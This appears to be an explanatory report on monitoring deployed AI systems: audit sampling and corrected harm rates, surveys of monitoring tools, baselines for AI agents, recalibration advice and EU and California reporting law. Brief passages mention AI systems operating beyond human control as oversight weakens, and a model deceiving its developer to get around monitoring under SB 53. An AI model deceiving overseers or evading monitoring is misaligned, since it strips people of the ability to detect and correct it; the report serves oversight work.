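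The main weakness of any fixed set is that it covers only the uses somebody thought of when writing it. If people start asking a chatbot to interpret their blood tests, a set without such questions won't show how often the chatbot gets them wrong. A similar gap appears when users adapt, as in the DALL-E experiment, where the old prompts showed only half of the improvement.

Operators can add recent questions to the set, but the new questions will change the average score. To keep the comparison fair, operators can also run the new questions on the old version while it is still available.

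### Random audits

Reviewers can also measure harm in current use by reading a random sample of this week's conversations, whether or not the classifier flagged them. The operator can then apply the prediction-powered correction described earlier to the classifier's figure for the whole service. If 1 stands for harmful and 0 for harmless:

**corrected rate = classifier's average over all conversations + average of (reviewer's label − classifier's label) in the sample**

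Suppose the classifier flags 0.38% of conversations. Reviewers check a random 20,000, of which the classifier flagged 76. They find 20 harmful conversations, including 15 that the classifier flagged. The classifier's average error is (20 − 76)/20,000 = −0.28 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 0.38% − 0.28% = 0.10%. If a new version of the classifier flags 0.60% of the same conversations, its average error will be about −0.50 points, and the corrected rate will still be about 0.10%.

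*Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) calls the correction a rectifier. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) makes no assumptions about the classifier's quality. A bad classifier makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the sample is random and the reviewers are right.

Averages of uncorrected classifier scores can be badly wrong. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) describes simulations in which researchers labelled up to 2,000 of 20,000 items, spread across ten bands of classifier score, and used the labels to calibrate the scores. In one simulation with a true rate of 20%, the estimate was 39.68% before correction and 20.40% after. In another, the corrected estimate was 24.14%, with a stated range of 23.55% to 24.67%, but the true rate was 23.13%, just below that range.

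Rare harm is hard to measure because people must read so many conversations to find it. At a true rate of 0.1%, 20,000 conversations contain about 20 harmful ones. Chance typically moves that count by √20 ≈ 4.5, so the 95% margin is about 9 cases either way, or 44%. A 20% rise in harm would add only four cases, too few to distinguish from chance. To detect such a rise four times out of five, reviewers would need to read about 430,000 conversations from before the rise and another 430,000 from after it. At a minute each, 20,000 conversations would take one person about 330 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work, and 430,000 would take about 7,200 hours.

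The 44% margin comes from the reviewers' labels alone. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) explains that predictions can reduce the variance of such an estimate, but the simple correction above would widen the margin to about 80% because the number of false flags in the sample, 61, also varies by chance. Since only about a fifth of the flags are right, the operator can count each flag as 0.2 instead of 1 in both parts of the formula. This reduces the margin to about 40%, slightly better than using the labels alone.

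Reviewers' mistakes matter more when harm is rare. If 20 of 20,000 conversations are harmful and reviewers wrongly mark one in every 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful, they will add about 20 false cases and double the estimated rate. A second person can quickly check the 40 marked conversations, but finding harmful ones that the reviewers missed would mean rereading the other 19,960.

An audit's result, like a flag rate, depends on the usage mix. During a canary test, the operator can audit the old and new versions separately to see whether the update is responsible for a change in the result, but this splits an already small number of cases between two groups.

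### Reading more where the risk is higher

Reviewers will find more harmful conversations if they read more of those that look risky. The estimate stays unbiased as long as every conversation has a known, nonzero chance of selection and each case counts in inverse proportion to that chance. If reviewers read one in ten conversations of some kind, each harmful one they find counts as ten.

Suppose a service has a million conversations in a week, and 1,000 of them are harmful. The classifier flags 3,800 conversations, of which 750 are harmful. Another 46,200 have borderline scores, and 200 of those are harmful. The remaining 950,000 look safe, but 50 of them are harmful. The table shows what reviewers can learn from 20,000 of these conversations.

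| What reviewers read | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 20,000 at random | 44% |
| All 3,800 flagged, 16,200 of the rest at random | 24% |
| All 3,800 flagged, 5,000 borderline, 11,200 that look safe | 15% |

The last plan cuts the margin by about two-thirds for the same work, but it would still miss a 20% week-to-week rise more than half the time. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) combines unequal chances of selection with a form of sequential test, using survey data on diabetes. An AI operator could use the same approach to update its estimate as reviewers work.

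Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the conversations that look safe. Reviewers would typically find one harmful conversation or none among those 11,200, and each one they found would represent about 85. These conversations are still worth reviewing because they would include any kind of harm that the classifier doesn't recognise. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it does a further review of a random 5% of the activity cleared by its first screen.

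If a new kind of harm added 400 cases a week, all with low scores, reviewers following the last plan would find about five of them. They would find eight by reading 20,000 conversations chosen at random, and none by reading only what the classifier flagged.

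## What reviews, surveys and rules say about practice

Large companies and researchers have shown that controlled comparisons and random audits can work, but little has been published on how many operators use them. The broadest overview is by Naveed and colleagues, who searched academic databases, a preprint server and Google, and kept 94 sources on monitoring machine-learning systems in live use. Of these, 37 are academic publications and 57 are grey literature (39 tool websites, 16 preprints, a technical report and a blog).

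### Few monitoring tools have published tests

Sixteen of the 94 sources report what practitioners do and find difficult. The other 78 present a monitoring approach or tool, and most contain no test of whether it works.

| Evidence in the source | Academic | Grey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Offline or controlled test | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluation in live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |

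Vendors often give adoption figures instead. Superwise reports that its product has monitored more than 10 billion model runs. Sentry claims over 600 users among Anthropic's engineers and says its tool shortens the time to resolve an incident by 20–30%. A buyer can't estimate the false-alarm rate from these figures, and faster repair doesn't help with faults the tool never detects.

The table may make the field look worse than it is, because a company can test a product thoroughly without publishing the results on its website. Naveed and colleagues also excluded methods with no sign of use by practitioners, however well they did on benchmarks. That rule would exclude much of the research on sequential tests, so their count fairly describes the tools on offer but not what researchers know how to do.

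The evidence is thinnest for generative AI, the category that includes chatbots. Of the 50 sources that cover it, 46 are grey literature and 33 are tool websites. Many of these tools use one language model to judge another's answers. Naveed's team found little evidence on how closely these judgements match those of users and experts, or whether they stay reliable as conditions change.

### What operators watch, and what they miss

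Operators mostly monitor what they can see without labels. The most common targets in the review are speed and cost, changes in inputs, changes in outputs, and safety violations. Concept shift ("concept drift" in the review) is the rarest target, appearing in only two of the 94 sources, although it is the kind of change that Solozobov's proxies missed.

The review also compares how many sources report a problem with how many offer help.

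| Problem | Sources reporting it | Sources addressing it | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling drift from normal variation | 9 | 18 | Separating real shifts from seasons, batch effects and noise |
| Setting thresholds | 15 | 19 | Repeated and false alerts |
| Missing labels | 15 | 8 | Knowing how far to trust a proxy |

The middle columns overstate how far drift has been solved, because Naveed and colleagues counted a source as addressing a problem if it dealt with any part of it. Most of the 18 sources counted for drift offer ways to measure a shift, but not to judge whether it matters. Practitioners in the review still complain of false and badly prioritised alerts, and making monitors more sensitive often just gives staff more to investigate.

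Finding the cause of an alert usually takes information from outside the model. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) surveys 94 studies that use such information, a different set from Naveed's 94. It gives the example of a shop whose model predicts which customers are about to leave. A sudden drop in page visits by younger users triggers a drift alert, which could have at least three causes.

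| Possible cause | Where to look | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A marketing campaign has brought in older shoppers | Campaign calendar | Wait |
| A competitor's sale has changed how younger people shop | Market data | Retrain the model |
| A change in data format has corrupted the records | Error logs and checks for stale data | Repair the data |

Choosing wrongly can make matters worse. If engineers retrain the model when the records are corrupt, for instance, it will learn from the corrupt records.

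Organisations use this sort of knowledge, but Leest and colleagues found that they often use it informally. An engineer launching a model might write a rule such as "raise an alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent", and record the reason only in a chat message or private notes. The next engineer then doesn't know why the rule was written.

A rule like that also doesn't adjust for the amount of traffic. Suppose 5% of active accounts are premium and the rule compares each day's share with that figure. On a service with 1,000 active accounts a day, the alert fires when the number of premium accounts falls below 45 or rises above 55, which would happen by chance on about two days in five. On a service with a million, chance would almost never trigger the alert, but a real change of 9% in the number of premium accounts, or 4,500 accounts, wouldn't trigger it either.

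*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Monitors probably missed a larger share, since the figure leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. The study covered cloud service failures, and the share could be quite different for harmful advice from a chatbot.

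### Baselines for AI agents

Security teams have used behavioural baselines for years, for example to notice when an employee's account signs in from an unusual place. Abnormal AI, a company that sells this kind of monitoring, surveyed 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. According to IT Brew, 87% said their organisation had mostly or fully implemented behavioural baselines, but 43.6% had difficulty defining normal behaviour for AI agents.

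The 87% and 43.6% add up to 130.6%, so if both refer to all respondents, at least 30% must have given both answers. The answers are compatible because the 87% concerns baselines for any user or system, while the 43.6% concerns agents alone. For example, a company that monitors sign-ins but not agents could truthfully give both. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports that about 76% of respondents said their organisation kept baselines for user sign-ins, but only about half said it did so for AI agents.

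Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that many companies lack a good inventory of their agents because they released them before setting up controls. She also thinks existing detection tools are designed more for human behaviour. Both explanations are plausible, but her employer benefits if companies believe they need better tools for monitoring agents.

About 72% of respondents said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities, such as agents and automated accounts, than from people. Yet far fewer had baselines for those identities than for human sign-ins. Nearly half rated their organisation "not at all effective" at maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five chose "very" or "extremely effective". Respondents rated their own organisations, so the survey can't show whether the confident ones detect more unusual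 behaviour.

It is hard to set a baseline for agents partly because many exist only briefly. A security chief quoted by Help Net Security described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine, where a team might see the network traffic but not know which agent produced it. An agent created for a single job has no 28-day history, so the operator has to compare it with other agents given similar jobs. Opening a payroll file, for example, is normal for an agent preparing salaries but alarming for one booking flights. The operator therefore needs a record of what each agent was asked to do.

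People with irregular habits cause a similar problem. A healthcare security leader gave the example of someone who uses a system several times in three months and then stays away for up to a year. A baseline built on recent activity would make that person's return look suspicious.

False alarms take up a lot of analysts' time because investigations are slow. Just over half of respondents said an anomaly usually took at least four hours to resolve after it was detected. If all four hours were working time, one analyst could deal with about ten alerts in a 40-hour week. Respondents named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as the main obstacles to wider use of baselines.

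Human attention can also drift. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) drew on 14 expert interviews to study how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control. They conclude that oversight weakens as agents prove useful, because operators check the results less critically and lose track of what the agents have done. People would then be less likely to report problems, and an operator could mistake the drop in reports for better behaviour. The concern is reasonable, but the researchers call their frameworks exploratory and haven't measured how quickly attention declines.

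### Advice on recalibration

Sidhu and colleagues propose that operators tune alerts to balance false alarms against missed incidents, and review that calibration periodically. Under the same principle, operators would set targets for the *mean time to detection*, the average detection delay, in proportion to the risk. The principle doesn't include a schedule or a statistical method.

That average can improve when monitoring gets worse, because it includes only the faults that someone eventually finds. Suppose a service has ten faults in a year. Its monitor finds five large ones after a day each and five small ones after 37 days each, for an average of 19 days. If the operator raises the threshold so far that nobody finds the small faults, the average drops to one day. An operator with such a target should also plant artificial faults and record how many the monitor misses.

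Naveed and colleagues give more detailed advice, which amounts to a procedure:

1. Before using old data to set a threshold, check that it still resembles the current model, data, operating conditions and season.
2. Test the threshold on a later period than the one used to set it.
3. Review baselines and thresholds whenever the model, prompts, tools, data processing or policies change.
4. Use both confirmed and dismissed alerts to adjust the threshold, along with a sample of cases that raised no alert.
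5. Check the result against expert judgement or real outcomes.

The sample in the fourth step matters because dismissed alerts can only suggest that a threshold is too strict. If staff dismiss 30 of 40 alerts, they have a good reason to loosen the threshold, but they won't see the faults it missed unless someone checks conversations that the monitor passed. The fifth step helps prevent recalibration from treating a slowly developing fault as part of the baseline.

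This advice is sensible, but it is an untested recommendation for future tools. It also contains no formula for the hardest decision, whether to accept a higher flag rate after a release as the new baseline.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also published a non-binding report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4, 2026). As the title suggests, it is about obstacles. Naveed and colleagues classify it as a workshop study with 30 participants and cite it, among other sources, for the lack of accepted monitoring standards. An operator is therefore unlikely to find an official method there for handling a shifted baseline.

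Companies' published policies are vaguer still. Sidhu and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that six explicitly described monitoring their models' outputs, while the other five mentioned it only ambiguously or without operational detail. In their summaries, only xAI's policy mentions automatic alerts when a monitored measure crosses a threshold. Internal practice may be much better, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's post-mortems suggest, but outsiders can't tell from these policies how a company sets its baselines.

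### What the law requires

European law comes closest to requiring this kind of monitoring. Two articles of the EU's AI Act concern providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An article of the older Medical Device Regulation covers AI software that counts as a medical device.

| Provision | Duty | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, under a written plan | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems |
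| AI Act, Article 73 | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Nothing, since each event counts on its own |
| Medical Device Regulation, Article 88 | Report statistically significant increases in the frequency or severity of certain incidents | The frequency or severity that the manufacturer foresaw |

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Articles 72 and 73 concern providers of those systems, so in practice the two duties will matter from the same dates.

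Article 72 requires monitoring in proportion to the risk, but it doesn't prescribe indicators, thresholds or a way to adjust for changes in use, so a provider could comply with either a fixed threshold or a reweighted one. The article also requires a written plan, which a regulator could examine after a failure.

Under Article 73, as Sidhu and colleagues summarise it, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. These deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so they do not limit how long detection can take. A company whose monitor takes a month to detect a fatal fault can still report on time.

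The reports could nonetheless help regulators measure that delay. A European Commission template has fields for the date an incident started and the date it was detected, and the delay is the difference between them. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the template doesn't formally define these dates. For a fault like Anthropic's routing error, a company might give the date of either the first misrouted request or the later surge as the start.

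The Act defines a serious incident by harm that has already happened, such as a death or a violation of fundamental rights, so a doubling of the flag rate for suicidal conversations isn't reportable in itself. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, also covers single events, but it includes some that have not yet hurt anyone, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report these incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

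Only Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation makes a change in a rate reportable. It covers non-serious incidents and expected side effects, if an increase could upset the balance between the device's benefits and risks. The manufacturer must state in advance, in its surveillance plan, how it will test for a significant increase and over what period. This makes it harder to pick a convenient method after seeing the data.

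The choice of method can still decide whether an increase is reportable. Suppose the manufacturer of a diagnostic program expected five minor incidents per 100,000 uses and recorded ten in a year with 100,000 uses. If the true rate hadn't changed, chance would produce ten or more about 3% of the time. The increase is therefore reportable under a test at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. If hospitals had instead used the program 200,000 times that year, ten incidents would match the expected rate.

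Article 88 refers to frequency, so it accounts for growth in use, at least when the manufacturer knows how often people use the device. It has no rule for the other shifts. If a news story prompts doctors to report incidents they would once have ignored, the recorded frequency rises and the manufacturer must decide whether its test should allow for that. It faces the same decision if hospitals start using the program on sicker patients. Surveillance plans are not normally public, so outside researchers can't see which of these adjustments manufacturers make.
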